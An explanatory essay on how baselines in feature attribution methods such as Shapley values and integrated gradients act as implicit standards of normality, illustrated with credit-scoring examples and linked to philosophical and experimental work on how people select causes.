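# Attribution baselines as implicit standards of normality

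## What a baseline does and what counts as normal

Feature attribution methods explain a predictive model's output for a single case. An attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, that gives each feature's contribution to the output. Such lists are useful to lenders because a scoring model may weigh many features at once, and US law requires a creditor that turns a consumer down to give the "principal reasons" for the decision (*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026).

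Every such list rests on a comparison. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) examine one declined applicant from simulated credit-bureau records. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue debt) and was using 53 percent of the available revolving credit (the kind a credit card provides). When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency accounted for the largest part of the difference in score. Sudjianto and Burakov then compared the applicant with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar. Those people used 27 percent of their revolving credit on average, and revolving credit became the leading factor. The applicant's record and the model were the same both times, but the two comparisons answer different questions, because asking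 why someone was declined leaves open whom they are being compared with.

### From a score to a list of reasons

The explained case, *x*, is the input whose score needs explaining, and the baseline, *r*, is the single reference input it is compared with. The model *f* gives each input a score. The difference, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*), is the score gap, and an attribution divides this gap among the features.

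The size of the gap to explain depends on the baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, discuss a high-income applicant whose predicted risk of default was 0.28, high enough for rejection. The average prediction was 0.14 over all applications and 0.05 over the accepted ones. The gap to explain is therefore 0.14 when the baseline is all applications and 0.23 when it is the accepted ones.

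One way to divide the gap comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value splits a joint cost or payoff among players. Start at the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how far the score moves at each switch. How far it moves for a given feature can depend on which others have already switched, so repeat the exercise for every possible order and take the average. That average is the feature's baseline Shapley value. With *n* features in a set *N*, it is

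$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}},\,r_{\text{rest}})-f(x_S,\,r_{\text{rest}})\Big]$$

Here *f*(*x*_S, *r*_rest) is the score when the features in *S* have their actual values and all the others have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*.

Suppose a lender computes risk as *f* = 10*u* + 20*m* + 4*um*, where *u* is credit utilization in tens of percentage points and *m* is the number of missed payments, and declines anyone who scores above 60. An applicant with 50 percent utilization and one missed payment scores 50 + 20 + 20 = 90. The baseline is an approved applicant with 30 percent utilization and no missed payments, who scores 30, so the gap to explain is 60 points. Changing utilization from the baseline value to the applicant's adds 20 points, and then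 adding the missed payment adds 40. In the other order, the missed payment adds 32 and utilization adds 28. Averaging the two orders attributes 24 points to utilization and 36 to the missed payment, so the missed payment ranks first.

Now change only the baseline:

| Baseline | Its score | Score gap | Utilization | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% utilization, no missed payments | 30 | 60 | 24 | 36 |
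| 20% utilization, one missed payment | 48 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| Zero on both features | 0 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

The second row shows, on a smaller scale, what happened to Sudjianto and Burakov's applicant. When the comparison case has also missed a payment, the missed payment explains none of the difference between the two. The zero baseline also ranks utilization first, but because nearly everyone looks like a heavy borrower compared with someone who borrows nothing.

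Integrated gradients, the other method that matters here, replaces the switches with a smooth journey. It follows the straight line from *r* to *x* and adds up the model's sensitivity to the feature along the way. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, write it as

$$IG_i=(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(r+\alpha(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

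The integral is the model's average slope with respect to feature *i* along that line, and the factor in front is the feature's distance from its baseline value. In the loan example with the first baseline, the slope for utilization rises from 10 to 14 as the missed payment is added. The average slope is 12 and utilization changes by 2 units, which again gives 24. For the missed payment, the average slope is 36 and the distance is 1, which gives 36.

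The two methods agree here because the model is simple. They differ for *f* = *x*₁*x*₂², going from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the baseline Shapley value gives each feature 1/2, while integrated gradients gives 1/3 to *x*₁ and 2/3 to *x*₂. Integrated gradients also works only on differentiable models, so it does not apply to ensembles of decision trees, as Sundararajan and Najmi note. Sudjianto and Burakov's credit model is such an ensemble.

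### Where baselines come from

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe a reference as the answer to the question "Compared to what?" Practitioners use four main kinds of reference.

- A zero baseline sets every feature to zero.
- An average baseline gives every feature its mean value in some population.
- A population-sampled baseline is really many baselines, drawn from a reference distribution, with the attributions averaged over all of them.
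- A group-specific baseline draws on one group only, such as the applicants in the passing band, whose scores are at or just on the approved side of the cutoff.

Users of SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-based tools, usually encounter the population-sampled kind of baseline. SHAP approximates Shapley values by sampling from what *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) calls a background distribution. Software often labels the sample "background data", which makes it sound like a technical detail. Merrick and Taly object to treating it as one, and think the person who wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately, to fit the question. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, they would compare it only with essays that got an A−, the next grade up.

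For images, an all-black picture is the usual candidate for a neutral baseline, one that represents only an absence of information. Tabular data rarely has an equivalent, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out, and the choice between zero, mean and median can shift the attribution fundamentally. In a credit record, for example, zero missed payments is excellent, zero years of credit history is poor, and zero income is alarming, so a baseline of all zeros describes a very unusual applicant rather than an absence of information.

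### The match and the oxygen

People face a similar problem of selection whenever they explain an event, because any event depends on many things. A fire started by a dropped match needs oxygen as much as it needs the match, yet hardly anyone would name the oxygen as the cause. Philosophers call it causal selection when people cite only one or a few of these factors as "the cause".

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) model the fire as *F* = min(*M*, *O*), where *M* is 1 if someone lights the match and *O* is 1 if there is oxygen. The equation treats the two factors alike, so Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish them by ranking possible situations from more to less normal. For each factor, they consider the situation in which it alone is missing and the fire does not start. The better cause is the factor whose absence gives the more normal situation. The match is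 the better cause here because a room with oxygen and no lit match is ordinary, while a lit match in a room without oxygen is bizarre.

Suppose instead that the fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen. The equation stays the same, but the ranking changes because the absence of oxygen is now normal. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that people would then be willing to call the oxygen a cause. A related example appears in an older work, *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They called a condition abnormal when it is not "part of the usual state or mode of operation of the thing under inquiry" (quoted in Lipton 1992, *Causation Outside the Law*).

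The baseline Shapley value reproduces the pattern. Suppose the case to explain is a fire, with a match and oxygen both present. If the baseline is an ordinary room, with oxygen but no match, the match gets a credit of 1 and the oxygen gets 0. If the baseline is a chamber where technicians routinely burn things but let in no air, the oxygen gets 1 and the match gets 0. If the chamber normally contains neither oxygen nor flame, each factor gets 1/2.

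Intuitions differ on that last case. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood suggested to Halpern and Hitchcock that the match might still be the main cause in the laboratory, since the match undergoes a change and the oxygen is just there. They reply that this treats the system's initial state as its default. In attribution terms, Livengood has picked a different baseline, in which the oxygen is already present and the match is not yet lit, so the match receives all the attribution.

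Both accounts have a part that describes how the outcome depends on the factors (the equations or the model) and a part that supplies a standard of comparison (the ranking or the baseline). Halpern and Hitchcock regard only the equations as objective, and say openly that context and values enter through the ranking. Their ranking differs from a single baseline in that it covers many situations, and can leave two of them unranked when neither is clearly more normal. A single baseline is one point, so a mildly unusual departure from it can be distinguished from an outrageous one only by how far each moves the score.

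Some philosophers distrust selecting one condition as the cause of an event. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause is the complete set of conditions and that nobody has any right to single one out. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, defend selection on practical grounds, arguing that it directs attention to the factors most suitable for intervention. A student who fails a test could truthfully reflect that a lion might have eaten the teacher, or that gravity might have weakened, but it is more useful to realize that drinking less the night before would have helped. A declined applicant similarly wants a list of reasons to show what they could change.

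### Two senses of "normal"

So far, the word "normal" has covered two ideas. A statistical norm is what is usual or frequent in some population, such as the typical temperature for a season. A prescriptive norm is what ought to be the case. Hitchcock and Knobe count moral rules, laws, institutional policies and standards of proper functioning as prescriptive norms. For example, a heart is supposed to pump blood, so one that fails to do so is abnormal even if every other heart in the ward is failing too.

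They argue that when people judge causes, they don't separate what people usually do from what people should do, but form one overall sense of how normal something is. Each kind of norm is often a rough guide to the other, since most people mostly do what they should. But this shortcut can go badly wrong. Halpern and Hitchcock recall the schools that made left-handed children write with their right hands, as though everyone ought to do what most people do.

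Baselines in credit scoring can also reflect either sense of "normal", or both. The average applicant is a statistical norm, while a record with no missed payments is closer to an ideal. The passing band mixes the two, because the lender's policy determines who belongs to it, but the typical debts and payment histories of those people are statistical facts.

### The argument in steps

The case for treating a baseline as a standard of normality runs as follows.

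1. An attribution explains a gap between the explained case and a baseline.
2. A feature that is already at its baseline value gets no credit for the gap.
3. When people select causes, factors that match the norm recede into the background in the same way.
4. So the baseline plays the role of a norm, whether or not anyone chose it as one.

Steps 1 and 2 follow mathematically. Both formulas give shares that add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*), a property called efficiency. If *x*ᵢ equals *r*ᵢ, the feature gets no credit, because switching it changes nothing, and in integrated gradients the factor in front of the integral is zero. For attribution, an abnormal feature is therefore one whose value differs from the baseline in a way that changes the score. Step 2 is weaker with a distribution of baselines, because a feature that the model uses is certain to get no credit only if every baseline in the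 distribution shares its value.

Step 3 is a claim about people, so no theorem can support or refute it. The evidence has to come from experiments in which people read about an outcome and judge what caused it.

Step 4 is an inference from the similarity between the other three steps, and it concerns function. Something functions as a norm here if it separates factors that recede into the background from those an explanation can cite, even if nobody intended it to. According to *Integrated Gradients*, part of the documentation for the widely used attribution software Captum, the baseline is zero for every input unless the user supplies another, so a person who has never thought about baselines still gets one. Computed comparisons that vary the baseline while keeping the model and the case fixed can show how much the baseline affects the explanation. Lenders' rules and habits are also relevant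 to step 4 because they show which comparison cases people accept as ordinary.

Lipton gives a reason not to call a baseline a norm. A man with a stomach ulcer eats parsnips and gets indigestion. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer. Hart and Honoré thought the two disagreed about what was normal. Lipton answers that the parsnips would explain why the man suffers at some times rather than others, even if he ate them at every meal, and that the ulcer explains why he suffers when other people do not. On this view, the explanation depends on the contrast case, or foil, and a factor can make the difference without being abnormal, so a baseline would be only a foil.

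That seems right for an explanation that states its comparison. "You scored lower than approved applicants with similar payment histories" includes its foil, and the reader need not think those applicants normal in any further sense. But many explanations leave the foil out. *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) reviews work in philosophy and social science which holds that people ask "why P rather than Q?", often without stating Q. According to this work, people tend to ask when something has surprised them, so Q is what they had expected. In an example Miller takes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, a dropped cigarette is a good explanation of a barn fire because ordinary barns also have oxygen and dry hay. A reader who gets a bare list of reasons has to fill in the missing comparison, and will most likely use the expected case. The argument is most plausible here, because the foil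 is also the norm.

The norm that a baseline sets is not necessarily a good one. A baseline of zero income separates normal from abnormal values as efficiently as a carefully chosen group of peers does. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an "important" variable may only be the one that differs most from the chosen baseline. Whether that difference deserves attention is open to argument. Halpern and Hitchcock make this point about norms with the example of a lawyer, who has to give reasons for what she treats as the default when she claims that a defendant did or did not cause some harm.

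## What the mathematics proves about baselines

A feature at its baseline value gets no credit, whatever the model. Integrated gradients gives it no credit because the distance factor in the formula is zero. In the baseline Shapley formula, each term compares the scores of two inputs that differ only in feature *i*, which has its actual value in one and its baseline value in the other. If *x*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ, the two inputs are identical, so every term is zero and so is the weighted sum.

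Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, prove both results and regard them as a defect. They show that the same holds for any method that multiplies a feature's distance from the baseline by some other quantity. They call such methods "biased to the reference value" because a feature can get zero even when the model relies on it heavily (a black pixel, say, when the baseline is a black image). Sarpong and Commey list the same property among the axioms, calling it "missingness". Whether it is a defect depends on the question. Zero is the right credit for a missed payment when the question is how the applicant differs from someone who has also missed one, but it is a bad answer when the question is what the model relies on.

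A feature can differ from its baseline value and still receive zero attribution. For example, if the model counts at most three late payments and the two applicants have four and five, late payments receive zero attribution.

In a linear model, *f*(*x*) = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, switching feature *i* from its baseline value to its actual one moves the score by the same amount at any point in the order. The slope is also *w*ᵢ everywhere on the line from *r* to *x*. Both methods therefore give

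$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-r_i)$$

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the two methods also agree on differentiable models that add up separate functions of single features, and on plain products of features. For these models, choosing between the two methods makes no difference, so the baseline is the only choice left that matters.

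The simplest product is *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, explained here at (1, 1). It needs both features to be nonzero, as a fire needs both a match and oxygen. Each feature gets 1/2 against the baseline (0, 0), but the second gets all the credit against (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey use this example to show that two attributions can disagree without either being wrong. The example also shows that the symmetry axiom depends on the baseline. The model treats the two features alike, and both have the value 1, but Sundararajan and Najmi require equal credit only when the baseline values are equal too.

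### One applicant, four baselines

Suppose a lender computes risk as

risk = 0.5 × utilization + 10 × late payments − 2 × file age

where utilization is in percent and file age is the number of years since the applicant first had credit. A declined applicant has 60 percent utilization, one late payment and a five-year file, and so scores 30 + 10 − 10 = 30. Because the model is linear, each contribution is just a weight times a difference. A negative contribution means that the feature makes the applicant look safer than the baseline.

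| Baseline | Utilization, late payments, file age | Score gap | Utilization | Late payments | File age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 30 | +30 | +10 | −10 |
| Average of all applicants | 50, 0.4, 10 | 21 | +5 | +6 | +10 |
| Average of the passing band | 55, 0, 6 | 14.5 | +2.5 | +10 | +2 |
| Average first-time borrower | 40, 0.5, 3 | 11 | +10 | +5 | −4 |

The lender could truthfully name utilization, file age or late payments as the leading reason for the denial, depending on the row. The contribution of file age also changes sign, because five years of credit history helps the applicant when compared with someone who has none but hurts when compared with someone who has ten.

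Fixing the baseline's score, for instance by requiring that it belong to someone who just passed, does not determine the attribution. The passing-band average scores 15.5. A person with the applicant's late payment and file age but only 31 percent utilization also scores 15.5, and compared with that person, utilization accounts for the entire gap. A third person with the same score matches the applicant on utilization and late payments but has had credit for twelve years and three months, so file age accounts for the entire gap.

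Anyone who wants a particular list of contributions can work backward to a baseline that produces it. A baseline value of *r*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ gives feature *i* a contribution of *t*ᵢ. This works for every linear model whose weights are all nonzero. The only obstacle is that the resulting baseline may be absurd. For instance, nobody has fewer than zero late payments, so late payments can't contribute more than 10 points here. Many baselines remain after the absurd ones are ruled out, and choosing among them requires a judgment about which applicants make a sensible comparison.

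A zero baseline still requires such a view, because what zero stands for depends on how somebody happened to code the data. Suppose the lender's programmers store file age as the number of years short of ten. The applicant's entry is still 5, and after the matching change to the formula every applicant gets the same score as before. But a zero in that column now means a ten-year file, so the contribution of file age goes from −10 to +10. Sundararajan and Najmi require that attributions stay the same when someone converts a feature to other units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Both methods satisfy this requirement as long as the baseline is converted the same way, but a software default of zero stays at zero.

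### Averaging over many baselines

When the reference is a whole distribution *D* of baselines, a standard way to score a set of features is to keep the applicant's values for those features, take the others from a randomly drawn baseline, and average the results. Merrick and Taly prove that the Shapley values of this averaged problem are the average of the baseline Shapley values:

$$\phi_i(x,D)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim D}\big[\phi_i(x,r)\big]$$

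The averaged score of each set of features is, by definition, the average of its scores under the individual baselines. Shapley values are linear, meaning that the Shapley values of a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the games' Shapley values. Averaging the scores and then computing Shapley values therefore gives the same result as computing Shapley values under each baseline and then averaging them.

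An attribution against a population is therefore an average of separate comparisons, and it can hide differences between them. If half of the lender's baselines have no credit history and half have ten years of it, file age contributes −10 in half the comparisons and +10 in the others, so the reported figure is 0. Merrick and Taly found similar cancellation in real data and recommend checking the spread of the contributions before trusting the average.

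The zero-credit theorem weakens here too. In a linear model, averaging over baselines gives *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − mean of *r*ᵢ), so a feature at the population average still gets zero credit. In a nonlinear model, it can get nonzero credit, because a case at the average may be unlike anyone in the population and the model may score it differently. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *x*² and the baselines are −1 and 1 in equal numbers, the case *x* = 0 is exactly at the average, but its attribution is −1 because it scores 1 point lower than every baseline.

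Merrick and Taly also show that a feature receives zero attribution if changing it never changes the model's output. Switching such a feature adds nothing in any order or against any baseline, so its average contribution is zero. A badly chosen reference distribution can distort the size, order and sign of contributions, but it can't produce a nonzero contribution for a feature that the model never uses.

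### The mover-hiring example

Merrick and Taly illustrate these results with a moving company that scores job applicants on two yes-or-no features, whether they are male and whether they lift well. One model gives a 1 to every man and a 0 to everyone else. The other gives a 1 only to men who lift well. In the applicant pool, 50 percent are men who lift well, 40 percent are men who don't, and the remaining 10 percent are women who don't. The applicant whose score is being explained is a man who lifts well, so he scores 1 under both models.

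Several published methods differ only in how they fill in the features that have not yet switched to the applicant's values:

| How the method fills in the other features | "Men only": male | "Men only": lifting | "Men who lift": male | "Men who lift": lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely (IME) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| People drawn from the pool (KernelSHAP) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
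| Each feature drawn separately from the pool (QII) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| People who share the features already known (SHAP as first defined) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

The averaging result reproduces the KernelSHAP row. For the model that hires men who lift, a woman who doesn't lift well differs from the applicant on both features, so each gets 1/2. A man who doesn't lift well differs only in lifting, which gets 1. Another man who lifts well leaves no gap to explain. Weighting these by their shares of the pool gives

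$$0.1\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)+0.4\,(0,1)+0.5\,(0,0)=(0.05,\ 0.45)$$

Lifting well gets nine times as much credit as being male, although the model requires both and treats them identically. The imbalance comes entirely from the pool, where nine in ten applicants are men but only half lift well. Being male is necessary but common in this pool, so it gets little credit, just as people rarely name oxygen as the cause of a fire.

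The size of the effect is easy to work out when the two features vary independently among the baselines. Let *p* be the share of baselines that are male and *q* the share that lift well. Being male gets full credit when only maleness is missing from the baseline and half credit when both features are missing, so its attribution is

$$(1-p)\,q+\tfrac12(1-p)(1-q)=\tfrac12(1-p)(1+q)$$

With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, this gives the 0.075 in the QII row. A feature gets less credit the more common it is in the reference population, and more credit the more common the other necessary feature is. Both effects follow from averaging over a population, without any theory of causal selection built into the formula.

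This property is worrying if the attributions are meant to reveal discrimination. Under the model that hires only men, being male gets an attribution of just 0.10 because the pool contains so few women. Under the other model, a comparison with a woman who lifts well would reveal the discrimination, since being male would get the full credit of 1. But the pool contains no such woman, so that comparison has no weight in the average.

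Researchers disagree about whether it is a fault to give unequal credit to features that a model treats alike. Sundararajan and Najmi count it as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that it makes intuitive sense, because if the question is why an output differs from the average output, the feature whose value is farther from its own average contributes more to the difference. They are defending a statistical norm as the standard of comparison, though they don't put it in those terms.

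### The dispute over conditional filling

The last row of the table seems to break the irrelevance result, since lifting gets half the credit under a model that never looks at it. The cause is a different way of filling in missing features. Write *R* for a randomly drawn member of the pool. The first three methods score a set *S* of features by unconditional filling, which the literature calls marginal or interventional. SHAP as first defined uses conditional filling, also called observational or on-manifold:

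$$v_{\text{uncond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,R_{\text{rest}})\big]\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(R)\mid R_S=x_S\big]$$

The conditional version averages only over people who share the features in *S* with the applicant. For the model that hires only men, the expected score is 0.9 when nothing is known about the applicant, because 90% of the pool are men. Learning that the applicant is male raises the score to 1, and so does learning that the applicant lifts well, because everyone in the pool who lifts well is a man. Whichever feature is added first gets 0.1 and the other gets nothing, so each averages 0.05 over the two orders.

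Neither of Merrick and Taly's results covers conditional filling, because both assume one fixed distribution of baselines. Under conditional filling, the comparison group shrinks each time another feature becomes known, so the standard of normality shifts from what is normal for applicants in general to what is normal for applicants like this one.

Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that conditional filling is a mistake. They distinguish a person's true features from the inputs that someone enters into the program. Being male and lifting well are correlated in the pool, but nothing inside the program connects the two inputs, and an operator could enter any combination. Since the aim is to explain the program's output, they ask what happens when someone sets one input and leaves the others alone. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this is an intervention, *do*(*X*_S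 = *x*_S), and its expected result is exactly the unconditional formula. Observing a value, by contrast, also changes what one should expect about everything correlated with it. Janzing and colleagues add that parts of SHAP's software already used unconditional filling as a convenient approximation to the conditional theory. They think the approximation was right and the theory wrong, so they consider attempts to "improve" the software by bringing it closer to the theory misguided.

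Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues defend the conditional version in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). They first object that unconditional filling combines features from different people. It may pair one applicant's age with another's credit history, so that the model scores a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit. The training data included nobody like that, so the model's output may be meaningless.

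They also built a case in which splicing gives the wrong answer. In their artificial data, an ordinary record has twenty features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1 percent of records that are outliers, the first five features read the opposite value from the other fifteen. A detector learned to classify the records perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should rank those five features at the top. Unconditional filling failed to rank them there in a quarter of cases when the readings had very little noise and in two-thirds when they had the most. Conditional filling made far fewer errors. None of the five values is unusual by itself, since readings of 0 and 1 are equally common. They are abnormal only in light of the other fifteen, so they are hard to detect with a standard that ignores how features go together.

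The third argument is that unconditional filling can conceal a model's dependence on the information in a feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to suppress its direct use of sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of the data. Unconditional filling gave sex zero credit in the adjusted network, while conditional filling produced similar explanations for both networks. The adjusted network was presumably getting the same information from features correlated with sex, which an auditor who relied on unconditional attributions would have missed. Frye and colleagues conclude that conditional filling measures a model's dependence on the information in a feature, however the model gets that information.

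In a variation of the mover example, conditional filling would mislead an auditor. Suppose a third model hires anyone who lifts well, man or woman. On the existing pool, it makes the same decisions as the model that hires only men who lift well, because the two differ only on women who lift well and the pool has none. Conditional filling gives both models identical attributions, with 0.028 for being male, so an auditor couldn't tell from them that only the third model would hire a woman who lifts well. Unconditional filling distinguishes the models, giving being male 0.05 under the model that requires it and 0 under the third model.

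So each version can hide discrimination that the other reveals. This supports the compromise that Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) propose in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which is to use unconditional filling to explain a particular model, such as a bank's, and conditional filling to learn about the world that the data describe. In one test, they ranked loan applicants' features by each kind of attribution and set them to the population average in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the unconditional ranking. In another test, they simulated patients' responses to a drug as a sum of the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

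These experiments are less decisive than they look, because each shows that a method does well by the standard it was built to meet. In a linear model, an unconditional attribution is by definition the change that comes from setting a feature to its average, so the loan test could hardly have come out differently. Janzing and colleagues ran simulations in which conditional filling had larger errors, but they measured error against *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − mean), which is the unconditional answer. Frye and colleagues' outlier test likewise defines the right answer by the correlations in the data.

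A third camp rejects both options. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) accepts that explanations should rest on interventions but objects that Janzing and colleagues ignore how features affect one another in the real world. If losing a job raises someone's utilization, an intervention on employment should also change utilization.

Researchers have not agreed on which version to use. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the unconditional view now dominates research and the most widely used software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), published the same month, describes the conditional version as standard. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree-based models, now default to unconditional filling, a change from earlier ones (*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley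 Feature Importance*, 2026).

### Why the axioms cannot choose a baseline

Advocates of Shapley values often point out that no other method satisfies four reasonable axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gap.
- Symmetry: players who always contribute equally get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who never contributes gets nothing.
- Linearity: the shares for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares for each game.

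The theorem is correct, but it applies to a game whose payoffs are already fixed. Turning a model into a game requires choosing a score for every set of features, including the empty set. With a single baseline, the empty set scores *f*(*r*), so the choice of baseline fixes the gap before the axioms are applied. This is why Sundararajan and Najmi describe efficiency as "part of the framing".

Each of the four rows in the credit table uses a different baseline. Each row adds up to its own gap and is the only division of that gap that satisfies all four axioms, so the axioms do not single out any one of these baselines.

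Stronger axioms don't determine which baseline to use. Sundararajan and Najmi add requirements for features that vary continuously, and prove that one set of axioms singles out the baseline Shapley value while a slightly different set singles out integrated gradients. For models such as *f* = *x*₁*x*₂², the two methods divide the gap between the baseline output and the actual output differently, so a person who has settled on one set of axioms can say which division is correct. But both theorems take the baseline as given, along with the model and the case, and establish one right answer for each combination of the three.

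The same is true of filling in missing values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compares eight versions of the Shapley value that use the same formula but take the missing values from different sources. No version was best on every measure. Merrick and Taly conclude that satisfying the axioms does not guarantee a relevant explanation.

Relevance has to come from the purpose of the explanation. For example, a declined applicant can't become younger, so Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that has the applicant's own age and differs only in things the applicant could change. The zero-credit theorem then guarantees that age will not appear among the reasons, even if the model counts it heavily. A lender who wanted to hide the influence of age could choose the same baseline.

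## Experiments on how people pick causes, compared with attribution scores

People who ask why a barn burned down rarely specify a baseline, because their listeners supply one. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) argue that people construct this baseline only after the event. A programmer, by contrast, sets a software default before any case arrives. According to them, an event brings to mind similar occasions and imagined versions of how things could have gone, and it seems abnormal if such alternatives come to mind easily. Someone who knows that Marty loved his aunt and tends to show his feelings may be surprised if he doesn't cry at her funeral, even if he rarely cries and nobody else there is crying. The surprise therefore doesn't come from a tally of how often people cry.

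Kahneman and Miller also hold that a "why" question presupposes a normal case. Asking why John was angry implies that he would normally have been calm, and a listener who disagrees can answer "Why not?" The presupposition limits the possible answers, because a default value can't serve as a cause. But a common trait can. According to Kahneman and Miller, people often explain odd driving by saying that the driver is young, elderly or female, although such drivers are common. They rarely explain it by saying that the driver is a middle-aged man, apparently because they imagine that driver by default, so people's baseline can be a stereotype rather than an average.

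Kahneman and Miller describe a 1981 experiment in which the comparison changed the reasons people gave. Researchers asked student nurses and graduate nurses why they had gone into nursing. The students more often mentioned features of the profession, such as the respect it commands, while the graduates more often mentioned personal qualities, such as liking people. For other participants, the question included a comparison. When asked why they had chosen nursing rather than another profession, most people in both groups talked about nursing. When asked why they had chosen nursing although most of their friends had not, both groups talked mainly about themselves. The students and graduates probably agreed about the causes but assumed different baselines when the question didn't give one.

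### Pens, dice and joint causes

The nurses' answers show that a comparison can change which reason people give, but they don't show whether people prefer abnormal causes. Researchers test for that preference using stories with joint causes, where the outcome needs both of two factors. Since both factors are necessary, any preference for one has to come from something other than the logic of the story.

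Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, trace the evidence on statistical norms to Hilton and Slugoski (1986). The best-known evidence on prescriptive norms is a story by Knobe and Fraser (2008). A receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. Both groups take pens anyway. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen when she needs to write down an important message. Participants tend to say the professor caused the problem.

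In a later version by Phillips and colleagues (2015), professors may take pens too, and participants were significantly less inclined to call the professor the cause. Both groups typically take pens in both versions, so the difference must come from the rule. Roxborough and Cumby (2009) made the rule conflict with what people usually did, telling participants that professors always took pens and assistants never did. Participants still tended to pick the professor. Icard and colleagues also report a study of abortion and euthanasia in which people with opposing moral views reached opposing conclusions about what the people in the stories had caused.

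Abnormal inflation is the tendency to give a joint cause more credit when it is less normal. Supersession is the related tendency to give a joint cause less credit when the other cause is less normal. In an experiment by Kominsky and colleagues (2015), Alex wins a game if a coin comes up heads and two dice total more than a certain number. He gets heads and rolls a 12. Participants gave the coin less credit when he had needed more than 11, which was very unlikely, than when he had needed more than 2, even though the chance of heads was the same both times.

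### A formula for causal strength

Icard and colleagues explain both effects with a simple model of how someone might judge whether factor *C* caused an outcome:

1. Imagine the situation many times, with *C* present more often the more normal it is.
2. Whenever *C* is absent, keep everything else as it really was, and check whether the outcome disappears. This tests whether *C* was necessary.
3. Whenever *C* is present, let the other circumstances vary, and check whether the outcome still occurs. This tests whether *C* is sufficient.
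4. The strength of *C* is the share of checks that come out positive.

Let *p* be how often the person imagines *C*, and *q* how often they imagine the other factor, *A*. Then

$$\kappa(C)=(1-p)\times\text{necessity}+p\times\text{sufficiency}$$

When the outcome needs both factors, *C* is necessary, so its necessity is 1. *C* is sufficient only when *A* is also present, so its sufficiency is *q*. The strength of *C* is therefore 1 − *p* + *pq*, which rises as *C* becomes less normal (abnormal inflation) and falls as *A* becomes less normal (supersession).

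The formula gives a different result for alternative causes, where either factor is enough and both are present. *C* was sufficient but not necessary, because *A* would have produced the outcome anyway, so its necessity is 0, its sufficiency is 1, and its strength is *p*. A more normal alternative cause should therefore get more credit, an effect that Icard and colleagues named abnormal deflation. They knew of no earlier work that had considered it.

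They tested the prediction in two online experiments with 480 people each. In one story, Suzy and Billy enter a room and a motion detector goes off. Suzy always follows the rules, while Billy either follows them or breaks them. The detector needs two people in some versions and only one in others. Participants rated their agreement that Billy caused it to go off, from 1 to 7. Three other stories had the same structure, and the second experiment replaced broken rules with unlikely events. These are the average ratings:

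| Kind of norm | Outcome needs | Factor violates the norm | Factor conforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Both factors | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Prescriptive | Either factor | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical | Both factors | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical | Either factor | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Both effects appeared with both kinds of norm, but deflation was the smaller effect. Icard and colleagues excluded participants who misremembered the rules or norms of their story, 54 in the first experiment and 110 in the second.

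The deflation result makes it hard to attribute the whole pattern to blame. Billy's behavior is just as bad when the detector needs only one person, but people then rate him as less of a cause if he breaks the rule. Blame or liking may still play a part. Inflation was weaker in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people don't like to credit a wrongdoer with something good.

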